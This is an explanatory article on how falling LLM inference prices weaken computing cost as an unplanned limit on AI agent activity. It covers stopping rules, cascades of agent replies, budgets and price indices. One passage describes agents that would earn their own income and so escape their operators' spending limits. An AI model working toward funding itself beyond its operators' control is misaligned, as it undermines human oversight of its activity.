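# Falling inference prices and compute cost as a limit on AI agent activity

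## How can the cost of computing slow an AI agent down?

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model (LLM), that works on a task over many steps without a person approving each one. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending an email. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next one. Each pass through this loop uses processor time and electricity, which cost money, so the expense can limit how many agents people run and how long an agent keeps trying. Nobody designed this limit as a safeguard, and it weakens as the price of a given level of AI capability falls. That price has fallen steeply since 2023.

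### Tokens, steps and who pays

Providers measure the use of a language model in tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. They usually quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for the text a model reads (input) and the text it writes (output). Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that combines computer science and economics, treats the token as a factor of production because making one uses processors, memory, power and time.

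An agent uses tokens at several points in its loop. According to He and colleagues, the agent loads its context (the instructions and the record of what has happened so far), generates reasoning tokens to plan, and acts. The result of the action then feeds into the next pass. One pass through the loop is a step, and all the steps an agent takes on one task make up a run. Agents that work in groups also exchange messages, which consist of tokens too. The answer that reaches the user can therefore be a small part of what the user pays for.

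A step costs the number of tokens it uses times the price per token, plus any fees for tools. Token prices vary widely between models. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3*, a 2026 briefing from an AI news site, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $30 per million output tokens and V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 87 cents. At those rates, a step that writes 3,000 tokens costs nine cents with GPT-5.5 and about a quarter of a cent with V4 Pro, not counting input tokens. The difference may be smaller over a whole task, because a cheap model may need more attempts or have to write out more reasoning to make up for its smaller size.

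A human sponsor pays for nearly all agents. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call today's agents "resource-dependent" because they run only as long as an operator, the person or company that deploys them, supplies accounts, computing and means of payment. Under a flat-rate subscription, however, one more action within the plan costs the operator nothing, and the provider bears the expense. According to The Decoder, providers could afford this while their customers were people in chat windows, because people type slowly, read the answers and take breaks. An agent can continue for hours. GitHub therefore began in June 2026 to move the chat and agent features of Copilot, its coding assistant, to credits tied to the tokens used.

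So the cost that affects behaviour is the marginal cost, which is what one more action costs whoever decides whether to take it. A provider may spend ten cents on a step that is free to the subscriber who orders it.

### Whether to act at all

An operator gains from an action when

p·v > c + k

where p is the chance that the action succeeds, v is what success is worth to the operator, c is the computing cost, and k covers the operator's other costs. Under k come tool fees, rented servers, payment charges, the time of anyone who checks the output, and the risk of losing an account.

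*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) measures a language model by the expected cost of one correct answer, which is the expected cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. Using the model makes sense when a correct answer is worth more than that. A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost-of-pass, however cheap its tokens. The paper's measurements, on models released between mid-2024 and early 2025, show that token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a correct answer. For problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the paper counted the cost of using either the model or a human expert, whichever was cheaper on each problem. The average was $14.67 a problem with GPT-4o mini, one of the cheapest models per token, because the expert still had to do most of the work. It was $2.03 with o3-mini, a reasoning model that costs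 more per token.

Suppose an operator wants an agent to write sales emails. One recipient in a thousand buys, and a sale brings in $40, so each email brings in four cents on average. If an email takes five cents of computing and one cent of other costs, the operator would lose two cents on each and so sends none. If the price of computing then falls a hundredfold, an email costs 1.05 cents in all, and the operator makes almost three cents on each with the same agent and recipients.

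With the same figures, the price fall lowers the smallest success chance worth acting on, (c + k)/v, from 0.15% to about 0.026%. That is less than a sixfold drop, because the other costs, k, have stayed at one cent. Once c is much smaller than k, further cuts in the price of computing have almost no effect on the decision. The number of extra emails the operator sends also depends on how many people have a success chance between the old threshold and the new one, which has to be found from data rather than the formula.

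The operator's calculation leaves out harm to third parties. If each email wastes five cents' worth of its recipient's attention, people as a whole lose by it, but the operator sends it anyway. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of markets in which AI agents act for buyers and sellers, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) count this kind of congestion among the frictions that agents introduce even as they lower the costs of searching and communicating. When computing was expensive, c happened to act partly as a charge for the harm, but it was poorly targeted. It also blocked emails that recipients would have welcomed, and it hardly deterred actions that are both harmful and lucrative. A fraud attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing in $5,000 is worth $5 on average to the fraudster, who would readily have paid six cents for it.

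### When to give up

Erol and colleagues assume that attempts are independent and that each succeeds with probability p, so an operator who knows p can expect to need 1/p attempts. But an operator whose agent has just failed twenty times seldom knows p. The failures may be bad luck, or the task may be impossible, for example because the file the agent is looking for does not exist.

A simple model captures this doubt. Let q be the probability, before the first step, that the task is solvable, and let h be the chance that a given step solves it if it is. After n failed steps the probability that the task is solvable has dropped to

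bₙ = q(1 − h)ⁿ / [q(1 − h)ⁿ + 1 − q]

The next step succeeds with probability bₙ·h, so its expected gain is bₙ·h·v. A rational agent, in the economist's sense of one that acts only when the expected gain covers the cost, stops as soon as bₙ·h·v falls below c. This rule is standard in the economics of research. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu derive the same cut-off for a project that ends with its first success, when nobody discounts the future. In the notation used here, work should stop once the probability that the project is feasible falls to c/(h·v). Their *Contracts for Experimentation* has the version in which time is divided into separate periods.

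In an illustrative case, a task has an even chance of being solvable (q = 0.5), each step has a 5% chance of success if it is (h = 0.05), and success is worth $20. A step is then worth at most $1. If each step costs ten cents, the agent stops when the probability that the task is solvable drops below 10%, which happens after 43 failed steps. If each step costs a tenth of a cent, the agent stops when that probability drops below 0.1%, after 135 failed steps. Making computing a hundred times cheaper therefore makes the unsuccessful run about three times as long.

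The agent's persistence responds so weakly to price because each failure multiplies the odds that the task is solvable by the same factor, 0.95. Reaching a threshold ten times lower therefore takes only about 45 more failures. Most of the extra persistence is also worthwhile. At the higher price the agent abandons about 11% of the tasks it could have solved, and at the lower price about 0.1%. On an impossible task the cost drops from $4.30 to under 14 cents, although the agent takes three times as many steps.

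An agent that makes no such calculation may stop only when it has spent a budget of $5. On an impossible task, it takes 50 steps if each costs ten cents and 5,000 if each costs a tenth of a cent. The operator pays $5 either way, but if the steps are login attempts or requests to someone else's server, the other party receives a hundred times as many at the lower price.

Many tasks have better and worse results rather than a single moment of success, and for these the response to lower prices lies in between. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies the economist Martin Weitzman's "Pandora's box" problem to language models. Each box costs something to open and contains a prize of unknown size; the searcher keeps the best prize found and must decide when to stop. Generating another answer to the same prompt is like opening another box. The best policy is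 to stop once the expected improvement from another attempt no longer covers its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that answers are equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $1, and that each attempt costs two cents. The searcher then stops at the first answer worth 80 cents or more, which takes five attempts on average. If the cost per attempt falls a hundredfold, the threshold rises to 98 cents and the average search becomes ten times longer, at 50 attempts.

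| What ends the run (illustrative) | Length at the old price | Length at a hundredth of it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing doubt that the task is solvable | 43 steps | 135 steps | about 3 times |
| An answer good enough to keep | 5 attempts | 50 attempts | 10 times |
| A $5 budget | 50 steps | 5,000 steps | 100 times |

The figure of 43 steps assumes that success pays only once. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) uses the same formula as above to update the odds after a failure, but studies a risky option that, if good, keeps paying each time somebody uses it. In this case, a patient searcher should keep going even when the next step's expected payoff is less than its cost, because one success leads to more. This applies to an agent looking for a reusable trick, such as a working sales pitch or a weakness in a common piece of software.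 With the values above, a payoff of $20 for each later success and a discount of 1% per step, the paper's formula for a lone searcher gives a stopping point of 78 failures at ten cents a step, compared with 43 for the one-off task.

Renault and colleagues also look at two searchers who can see each other's activity but not each other's results. Each takes the other's persistence as a sign that the other may have found something, so both search for longer. In the equilibria where neither searcher randomises, the pair makes between one and two times as many attempts as would be best for them jointly. Agents that belong to one operator could avoid any excess attempts by sharing their results, but agents of rival operators would have less reason to share.

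In one kind of search, the price of computing affects whether an agent starts but not when it stops. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) models a searcher who works through a limited set of options, at most one of which succeeds, and each failure rules out the option just tried. For example, a fault might have an even chance of being in one of 100 equally likely files, and otherwise be somewhere else. The first file has a 0.5% chance of containing it. After 90 clean files, the chance that the fault is in any of the remaining ten has dropped from 50% to about 9%, but each of those ten now has a 0.9% chance of containing it. If opening the first file was worth the money, opening each later one is too, so the agent has no reason to stop until it finds the fault or runs out of files.

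An agent's capability also affects when it should stop, and a more capable agent may need to stop later or sooner. If each step still costs ten cents and success is still worth $20, an agent with a 1% chance of success per step is only just worth starting. At 2%, it should continue for 55 failures. The number then falls to 43 at 5% and 17 at 20%, because a stronger agent's failures are better evidence that the task cannot be done. Longer runs therefore don't necessarily show that cheaper computing has made agents more persistent, since the agents and their tasks have changed over the same years.

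### Actions that set off other actions

Agents also respond to one another. A message draws replies, a bug report sets another agent to work, and an agent may hand parts of its task to copies of itself. If each action triggers m others on average, one initial action leads to m in the next round, m² in the round after that, and so on. For m below 1 the rounds shrink, and the mean total, counting the first action, is

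1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

When m is above 1, each round is larger on average than the last. A chain may still die out early by chance, but one that survives its first rounds keeps growing until something external limits it.

Cost lowers m, the average number of responses to each action, because operators or the software they set up screen out responses that are worth less than they cost. If m would be 1.25 when responses are free, a cost that screens out 40% of them lowers it to 0.75, and chains average four actions. A cost that screens out only 10% leaves m at 1.125, and a chain can continue until the money runs out. If the number of responses to each action varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution, about one chain in five would never end on its own.

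The dividing line in this example is 20% screened out. As the share screened out falls toward that line, the mean chain grows steeply, from 16 actions at 25% to 80 at 21%. A modest fall in price can therefore have little effect when the share is well above 20% and a large effect when it is close, whereas the effect on a single agent that weighs its chances is gradual.

One large set of data on agents replying to agents comes from Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 on which only AI agents may post. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) analysed its first week, with some 223,000 comments. Posts that drew any comments received 5.57 direct replies on average. Those replies received an average of only 0.153 replies each, and comments at the next level 0.008. Fewer than one comment in ten got a reply, though half of the replies that did come arrived within five seconds. Eziz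 calls the pattern compatible with a "strongly subcritical regime", meaning m far below 1. A version of the formula above, adjusted for the special position of the original post, gives 6.6 comments per thread, close to the true average of 6.43. This match is a weak test, since both numbers come from the same threads. It is more informative that replies to comments would have had to become more than six times as frequent before conversations could sustain themselves.

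It is unclear whether cost kept the chains so short. Eziz has no data on what the agents' owners paid, and lists other possible causes, including how the site ranked posts, throttling by moderators, and agents that ran in scheduled batches. A chain with m above 1 can also end for reasons other than money. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) models groups of LLM agents in which each claim that an agent adopts generates new claims, and cascades grow rapidly once the average number of new claims per adopted claim exceeds one. In practice the cascades stay finite, because a group has a limited number of agents, limited context and communication capacity, and tasks of limited depth.

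### A price and a budget

In all three calculations, the cost of computing can act as a price or as a budget. A price discourages actions before they happen, starting with the least valuable. A budget has no effect until it runs out, and then it stops all actions, whatever their value. It limits the number of actions to B/c, where B is the budget and c is the cost per action. If c halves, the same budget allows twice as many actions unless somebody lowers it.

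The price of computing slows an agent down only if a person or a program compares it with the expected gain, and language models do not have this comparison built in. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026), a study of when to cut short a model's reasoning, splits the decision between two components. The first estimates from the model's internal states how likely the answer is to be correct. The second, a stopping policy, weighs correctness against the number of tokens used times a price per token. Changing the price changes the value of stopping at a given point, but not what the first component has to predict. The designers choose this price and could set it above what the provider charges. If an operator has not installed such a policy, the agent can continue a run that is making no progress, and the price per token affects only the size of the bill.

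A budget is more dependable than price for limiting an agent that doesn't weigh an action's benefit against its price. Price failed to stop the earlier chain with m at 1.125, but a $5 limit will stop it after 50 actions at ten cents each, or 5,000 at a tenth of a cent. The limit has to cover the whole chain, because if every agent that joins brings its own budget, the money available grows with the activity.

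A budget would limit an agent even less if the agent earned its own income. According to Qu and colleagues, an agent can support itself only if its expected revenue at least equals the combined cost of inference, tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Such an agent would run out of money only if its earnings stayed below its costs for long enough, and cheaper inference lowers the earnings it needs. Qu and colleagues concede that there is still little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions, and they expect the first to do so in narrow lines of work or for limited periods.

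## How fast has the price of a given capability fallen?

The email example in the previous section assumed that computing became a hundred times cheaper. How soon that happens depends on which measure of price is used. Published rates of decline since 2023 range from 7% a year to a factor of 900 a year, mostly because researchers held different things constant.

### What counts as the same product

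Language models change too fast for researchers to track their prices the way statisticians track the price of bread, which changes little as a product from year to year. Researchers have dealt with this problem in three ways.

The threshold method fixes a score on a test, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and compares those models' prices. It suits a buyer who needs only that score and switches as soon as a cheaper model reaches it.

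A matched-model index compares each model's price with the same model's price a month earlier and averages the changes. A new model enters the comparison only in its second month, so the index leaves out whatever buyers gain when a better model is released at the old price. This omission is large in this market because, as Zhu (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence*, new models tend to enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass.

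A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how much more buyers pay for a better model. Removing that effect from the price change across the whole market leaves the price change at constant quality.

A hypothetical market shows how much the results can differ. Between the two years, sellers release two new models and leave the prices of existing models unchanged.

| Model | Test score | Price per million tokens, year 1 | Price per million tokens, year 2 |
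|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $1 | $1 |
| B | 50 | $2 | $2 |
| C | 60 | $4 | $4 |
| D (new) | 60 | – | $0.25 |
| E (new) | 70 | – | $8 |

A matched-model index shows no change here, but the lowest price for a score of 60 has fallen 16-fold, from $4 to 25 cents. The hedonic index is based on a regression of the logarithm of the eight prices on score and year, in which ten more points go with a price about 71% higher. The average (geometric mean) price has fallen from $2 to $1.74 while the average score has risen from 50 to 56, so prices at a constant score are 37% lower. The most capable model on sale costs twice what the most capable one cost a year before.

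These figures are all correct, but they apply to different buyers. Someone who stays with model C saves nothing, someone who moves from C to D saves 94%, and someone who always buys the best model pays double. The 37% applies to the price list as a whole, and no single buyer's bill may actually fall by that much.

### The cheapest way to reach a score

Early estimates used the threshold method. In 2024 Appenzeller, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that prices were falling about tenfold a year, according to Zhu. In 2025 Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, applied the method to six benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. They found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score used as the threshold.

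One benchmark in Epoch AI's price table is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In March 2023, only GPT-4 could reach GPT-4's score, at $37.50 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo reached it for $15 in November 2023, Claude 3 Haiku for 50 cents in March 2024, and Phi 4 for 12 cents in December 2024. Epoch AI fitted a line through these four models and two others, and found that the price fell 40-fold a year. The first and last prices alone give a rate of about 27-fold a year.

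The highest rates are based on much less data. The price of matching GPT-4o on the same exam fell about 60-fold in the seven months to December 2024, and extrapolating a line through the four models to a full year gives a fall of close to 900-fold. Cottier and colleagues warned that the fastest drops were also the most recent and might not last.

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* quotes a figure from Stanford's AI Index for 2025 that the price of a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. That is a fall of about 22-fold a year. Both prices also appear in Epoch AI's table, so the figure is hardly independent confirmation.

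These early studies compared prices per token, which overstates the saving when newer models use more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, instead calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied each model's lowest posted prices, taken from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025, by the number of tokens the model had used on the test. This gave 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond. They also used a mathematics test modelled on the AIME competition, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, for which they had only 21 prices for 19 models.

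They then fitted, for each benchmark separately,

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t + error

where cost is the price of running the benchmark, t is time in years and logit(score) is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a further point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in the logarithm of cost for models with the same score, so the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. In their main analysis Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, on the grounds that a thrifty user would not choose it.

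Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The rate dropped by almost half when they included the inferior models they had excluded. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest score band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They say their rates are lower than Epoch AI's 2025 estimates because they counted the extra tokens, left out the first years of the market, and had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. They consider their results closer to those of Erol and colleagues, who found that the expected cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

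In the same period, running the best models available became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length, which outweighed the fall in the price per token. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run o3 at its high setting. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a fixed cost per run, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast as they did overall. Costs have therefore risen for an operator who always wants the strongest agent, even as last year's agent has become cheaper to run.

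The most recent threshold estimate also shows one of the fastest declines. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Like Gundlach and colleagues, they count the tokens a model uses as well as the price of each. According to Zhu, they search across models, reasoning settings and token budgets for the cheapest way to reach each score. Their five benchmarks cover mathematics, science, chess puzzles and other games.

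Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report. The score is adjusted for lucky guesses and corresponds to 81.25% correct answers, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains. Reaching that score cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3, which Roodman and Bye date to January 2025. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for four hundredths of a cent a question, a 725-fold fall. The example is far from typical, since it implies that the price fell more than 80-fold a year.

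Prices fall fastest when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye report a drop of 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, when a model has just reached a score for the first time. Two years later, the rate is 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until rivals catch up, though according to Pplware their report does not test this. The kind of task makes less difference, with prices falling 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics.

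Emberson and Roodman compare these rates with those of earlier technologies. DNA sequencing became 1.84 times cheaper a year between 2001 and 2025, computing 1.51 times between 1940 and 2001, and household electricity in the United States 1.05 times between 1892 and 1973. The comparison is loose because a kilowatt-hour is a uniform product with a market price, and an exam score is not. Companies may also train their models for the tests, which lowers the price of a high score more than the price of useful work. Few users switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears. Pplware lists the last two points among the report's own caveats.

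### An index for the whole market

Zhu asks a question closer to that of a statistical office, which has to track everything on sale and not only the best bargain. The data consist of 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, most of them recovered from archived web pages, and 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. No benchmark covers all the models, so Zhu first combines the scores into a single estimate of capability for each of 782 models. The hedonic regression is

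log(p) = α + β·θ + δₜ + error

where p is a model's posted price per token in month t and θ is its estimated capability. The coefficient β measures how much more the market charges for a more capable model, and δₜ measures the level of prices in month t for models of equal capability. Zhu re-estimates the regression in overlapping 13-month windows, because β itself changes: the extra charge for capability shrank over the period.

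From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The matched-model index fell by 7% a year, so it missed most of the decline. The average posted price of the models in the analysis rose by about 7% a year, so the whole quality-adjusted fall came from better models.

The price also fell in jumps. Half of the total change came in February and September 2025, because new models entered the index, above all DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February and the small versions of GPT-5 in September. The prices of models already on sale barely moved in those months. From January to July 2026 the index rose by an estimated 5%, though the interval includes a fall of up to 17%. A few missing launches can produce a flat half-year in a series like this, and Zhu warns against using the rate to forecast.

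The paper's first version, from August 2026, reported a faster fall of 0.73 a year, or about 52%. Its data included August, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. Zhu later concluded that the sharp drop that month reflected the change of source. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero. The data in the November version therefore end in July.

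The capability scale is a larger source of uncertainty. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones, and six of the nine that Zhu could check behave differently for models released in different years, as would be expected if some models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out the six hardly changes the ranking of models (the two rankings correlate at 0.998), but it makes the price index fall more slowly, because the index also depends on the distances between models, which the ranking barely reflects. If the capability estimates are taken at face value, the yearly fall shrinks from 0.89 to 0.38 in logarithms. Zhu's main estimate, which treats measurement error more cautiously, shrinks from 0.51 to 0.34, and its interval then includes zero. Across all the variants, the price falls by between 29% and 59% a year.

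Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish a decline. All twelve intervals include zero, and the three versions of the series disagree on whether the price rose or fell. The data are weak because Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, counted the tokens each model needs per task only in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. The November version withdraws the per-task result of the first. Zhu notes that the series cannot test Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold decline because it includes only 14 of the 87 models on their list of cheapest routes. The two results therefore do not contradict each other.

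### Why the rates lie so far apart

The last column of this table shows how long the price would take to fall a hundredfold at each rate, as in the email example.

| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Yearly fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, Epoch AI | Cheapest model at a fixed score, per token | 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold | 8 months to 2 years |
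| Gundlach and colleagues | Models at equal scores, per benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 3 years |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest route to a fixed score, per question | Since 2023 | 13-fold | under 2 years |
| Zhu, hedonic | All listed models at equal capability, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (40%) | 9 years |
| Zhu, matched-model | Each model with itself, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold (7%) | 66 years |

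Zhu's data show that the difference between the cheapest model and the average one, illustrated in the invented table, explains only part of the gap between 13-fold and 1.7-fold. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability, which is close to the threshold method. That price fell about 1.6-fold a year for models better than the January 2025 median and about 2.3-fold a year for models better than three-quarters of those on sale at that date, both still far below 13-fold.

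Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the performance levels chosen. Several models had already passed Zhu's two levels by January 2025, whereas Emberson and Roodman include scores that models had only just reached, where prices fall fastest. Emberson and Roodman also measure cost per question, which includes savings from using fewer tokens, while a price per token does not. Training models for the benchmarks would also raise their rate more than Zhu's, since they rely on five benchmarks and Zhu on 64.

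Another likely factor is that Zhu gives every listing the same weight, whether or not anybody uses it. Zhu ran a separate check for 2025 on 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. The hedonic index for these models fell about 7-fold that year when unweighted, and about 21-fold when models were weighted by the tokens they processed. These rates resemble those of the threshold studies. The group is small and the intervals are wide, but the check suggests that prices of the models people used fell much faster than the 40% for the whole market.

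The threshold rates are the better guide to the cost of an agent's action when the work is simple and the volume is large. An operator who sends a million emails a day has a strong incentive to find the cheapest adequate model, and can usually switch by changing a line in a configuration file. The same operator might need a much stronger model for a fraud that involves long conversations, and the price of the strongest models has not followed the same trend. The threshold rates are also more reliable for tasks that resemble an exam, with a short question and a clear answer, than for a run of several hundred steps.

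### What has brought prices down

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the fall in price to better hardware, better algorithms and stronger competition. To separate these causes, they look at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any company with suitable chips can offer such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They divide the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware prices, which leaves a factor of about three a year. They attribute this factor to algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data, distillation (training a small model on the output of a large one) and designs that use only some of a model's parameters for each token. The estimate assumes that the profit margins of companies hosting the models did not change much. If margins shrank, competition accounts for part of the factor of three.

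Hardware contributed less than algorithms. Epoch AI calculates that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Performance per dollar barely improved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation of chips. Multiplying a factor of 3 for algorithms by 1.49 for hardware gives about 4.5 a year. That is just below the 5 to 10 that Gundlach and colleagues found, and leaves a factor of 1.1 to 2.2 for competition and everything else.

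In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. This means each unit of computing capacity could handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before.

However, Zhu notes that posted prices may be far from cost in a market where companies subsidise their products or set prices for strategic reasons. A provider can reverse a price cut it made to win customers, but it can keep using a better algorithm to hold down its costs. Posted prices also leave out discounts for large customers, which are mostly confidential, so the prices big operators pay may have fallen faster or slower than these studies measured.

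### Price lists in 2026

Some existing models did get cheaper. PYMNTS reported in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their prices within six weeks. OpenAI's 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna in July was the most striking, since existing users benefited without changing anything. The cut would barely move an unweighted index, because Zhu's panel had 295 listings that July, and an 80% cut to one of them lowers the average by about half a percent. But 72% of the models that Zhu could compare between July and August kept the same lowest price.

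New models still made the larger difference. The Brooks Review's *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026) compares the August prices of nine models with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, the same as for GPT-5.5 before it. Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 5, which scored 61, and $50 for Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

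Prices varied most among lower-scoring models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, scored 51 at $4.40 per million output tokens, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 50 at 28 cents. That 16-fold difference is about as large as the one between C and D in the invented market. By switching from GLM-5.2 to V4 Flash, which was on sale in the same month, an operator could have cut the price per token as much as by waiting a year or more at the rates that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The saving per task would have been smaller, since V4 Flash used nearly twice as many tokens.

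A lower list price does not always mean a lower bill, even within the same model family. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in September, it cut by 75% the charge for writing to the cache, which stores text so the model does not have to process it again. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), the cost per task on the Intelligence Index rose from $3.14 to $3.69 because the new model's reasoning and answers cost more.

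## Has it become cheaper to have an agent do a task?

A lower price per token makes a task cheaper only if the agent doesn't use enough extra tokens to cancel the saving. Agents use many tokens, and the cost of a run rises faster than the number of steps. Whether a task has become cheaper therefore depends on how long it is and on whether the operator keeps giving agents the same work or gives them harder work as models improve.

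### Why the bill grows faster than the run

A language model remembers nothing from one call to the next. At every step the agent's software therefore sends it the whole history of the run: the instructions, the earlier actions and their results. If each step adds a tokens to the history, the model reads a tokens at the first step, 2a at the second, and so on. Over n steps the software sends

a + 2a + … + na = a·n(n + 1)/2

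input tokens. With 2,000 new tokens a step, a run of 50 steps sends 2.55 million and a run of 100 steps sends 10.1 million. At $1 per million tokens, the shorter run costs $2.55 and the longer one $10.10, so twice as many steps cost almost four times as much. The hundredth step alone costs 20 cents, compared with a fifth of a cent for the first.

Providers soften this growth with prompt caching, which means charging less for text that the model has already processed. For GPT-5, according to Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and a tenth of that for cached ones. If P is the price per input token and r the fraction of it that the provider charges for repeated text, the input for a run costs

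P·a·[n + r·n(n − 1)/2]

The first term in the brackets is the cost of new text, and the second is the cost of repeated text. If r is 0.1, the 50-step run costs about $0.35 and the 100-step run $1.19. Caching makes both runs at least seven times cheaper, but doubling the number of steps still more than triples the cost. In any run of more than 21 steps, the repeated text costs more in total than the new text, despite the discount. The example leaves out output tokens and the fee that some providers charge for writing to the cache.

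This growth changes two results from the opening section, which assumed that every step costs the same. There, a hundredfold fall in price stretched a $5 budget from 50 steps to 5,000. With a growing history and no caching, $5 pays for 70 steps at $1 per million tokens and for 706 steps at a hundredth of that price. The run becomes ten times longer instead of a hundred, because the bill grows with roughly the square of the number of steps. (By then the history would hold 1.4 million tokens, more than many models can read.)

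An agent that estimates its chance of success should also give up earlier when its growing history makes each step cost more. For the earlier $20 task with an even chance of being solvable, the agent should stop after 122 failures if every step costs a fifth of a cent. With the growing history, it should stop after 79 failures if the provider caches repeated text, and after 45 if it doesn't.

Operators can remove this constraint through compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary. Once the history stops growing, each further step costs about the same, so the total cost rises in proportion to the number of steps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had their software summarise the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. The agent in the example would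 reach that point after 65 steps.

Compaction doesn't always save money. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested having the agent rewrite a short working memory after every step. The text sent at each step stayed near three times its initial size, whereas a full history grew to fourteen times. But every rewrite took an extra model call. The agents wrote 2.3 to 3.5 times as many output tokens, the most expensive kind, while their total input barely changed, and the cost per task rose by 20% to 80%. Summarising only when the history gets long, as McFadyen and colleagues did, requires far fewer extra calls.

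### What a coding task uses

Bai and colleagues measured how many tokens agents use in practice by running an agent on the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, four times per problem with each of eight models. On average, a problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation with a model about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a reasoning problem that a model answers in one go. Most of the extra tokens were input. Input grows quadratically if the history grows by similar amounts at each step, as calculated above, although Bai and colleagues call the growth exponential, which would be faster.

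The agent uses 1,200 times as many tokens as the conversation, but the difference in cost is smaller because the provider discounts most of the repeated text. If nearly all of the agent's tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the agent would still be about 120 times as expensive. Gundlach and colleagues measured a five- to tenfold yearly fall in the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. At that rate, it would take two to three years for falling prices to offset the agent's extra cost. A company that moved its programmers from chat to agents in 2025 could therefore easily have seen its bill rise while every price it paid was falling.

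The token price that matters most to an agent's operator varies by setting. In Bai and colleagues' detailed analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest expense in every phase of the work. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found a different pattern in 2,700 runs with Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. Output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, and new input made up another 13.4% of the cost. The cache supplied 96.3% of the input. Smékal attributes this split to the price list and the share of input that comes from the cache, and warns against applying it to other models. A cut in the price of cached input may therefore lower the bill substantially for one agent and only moderately for another.

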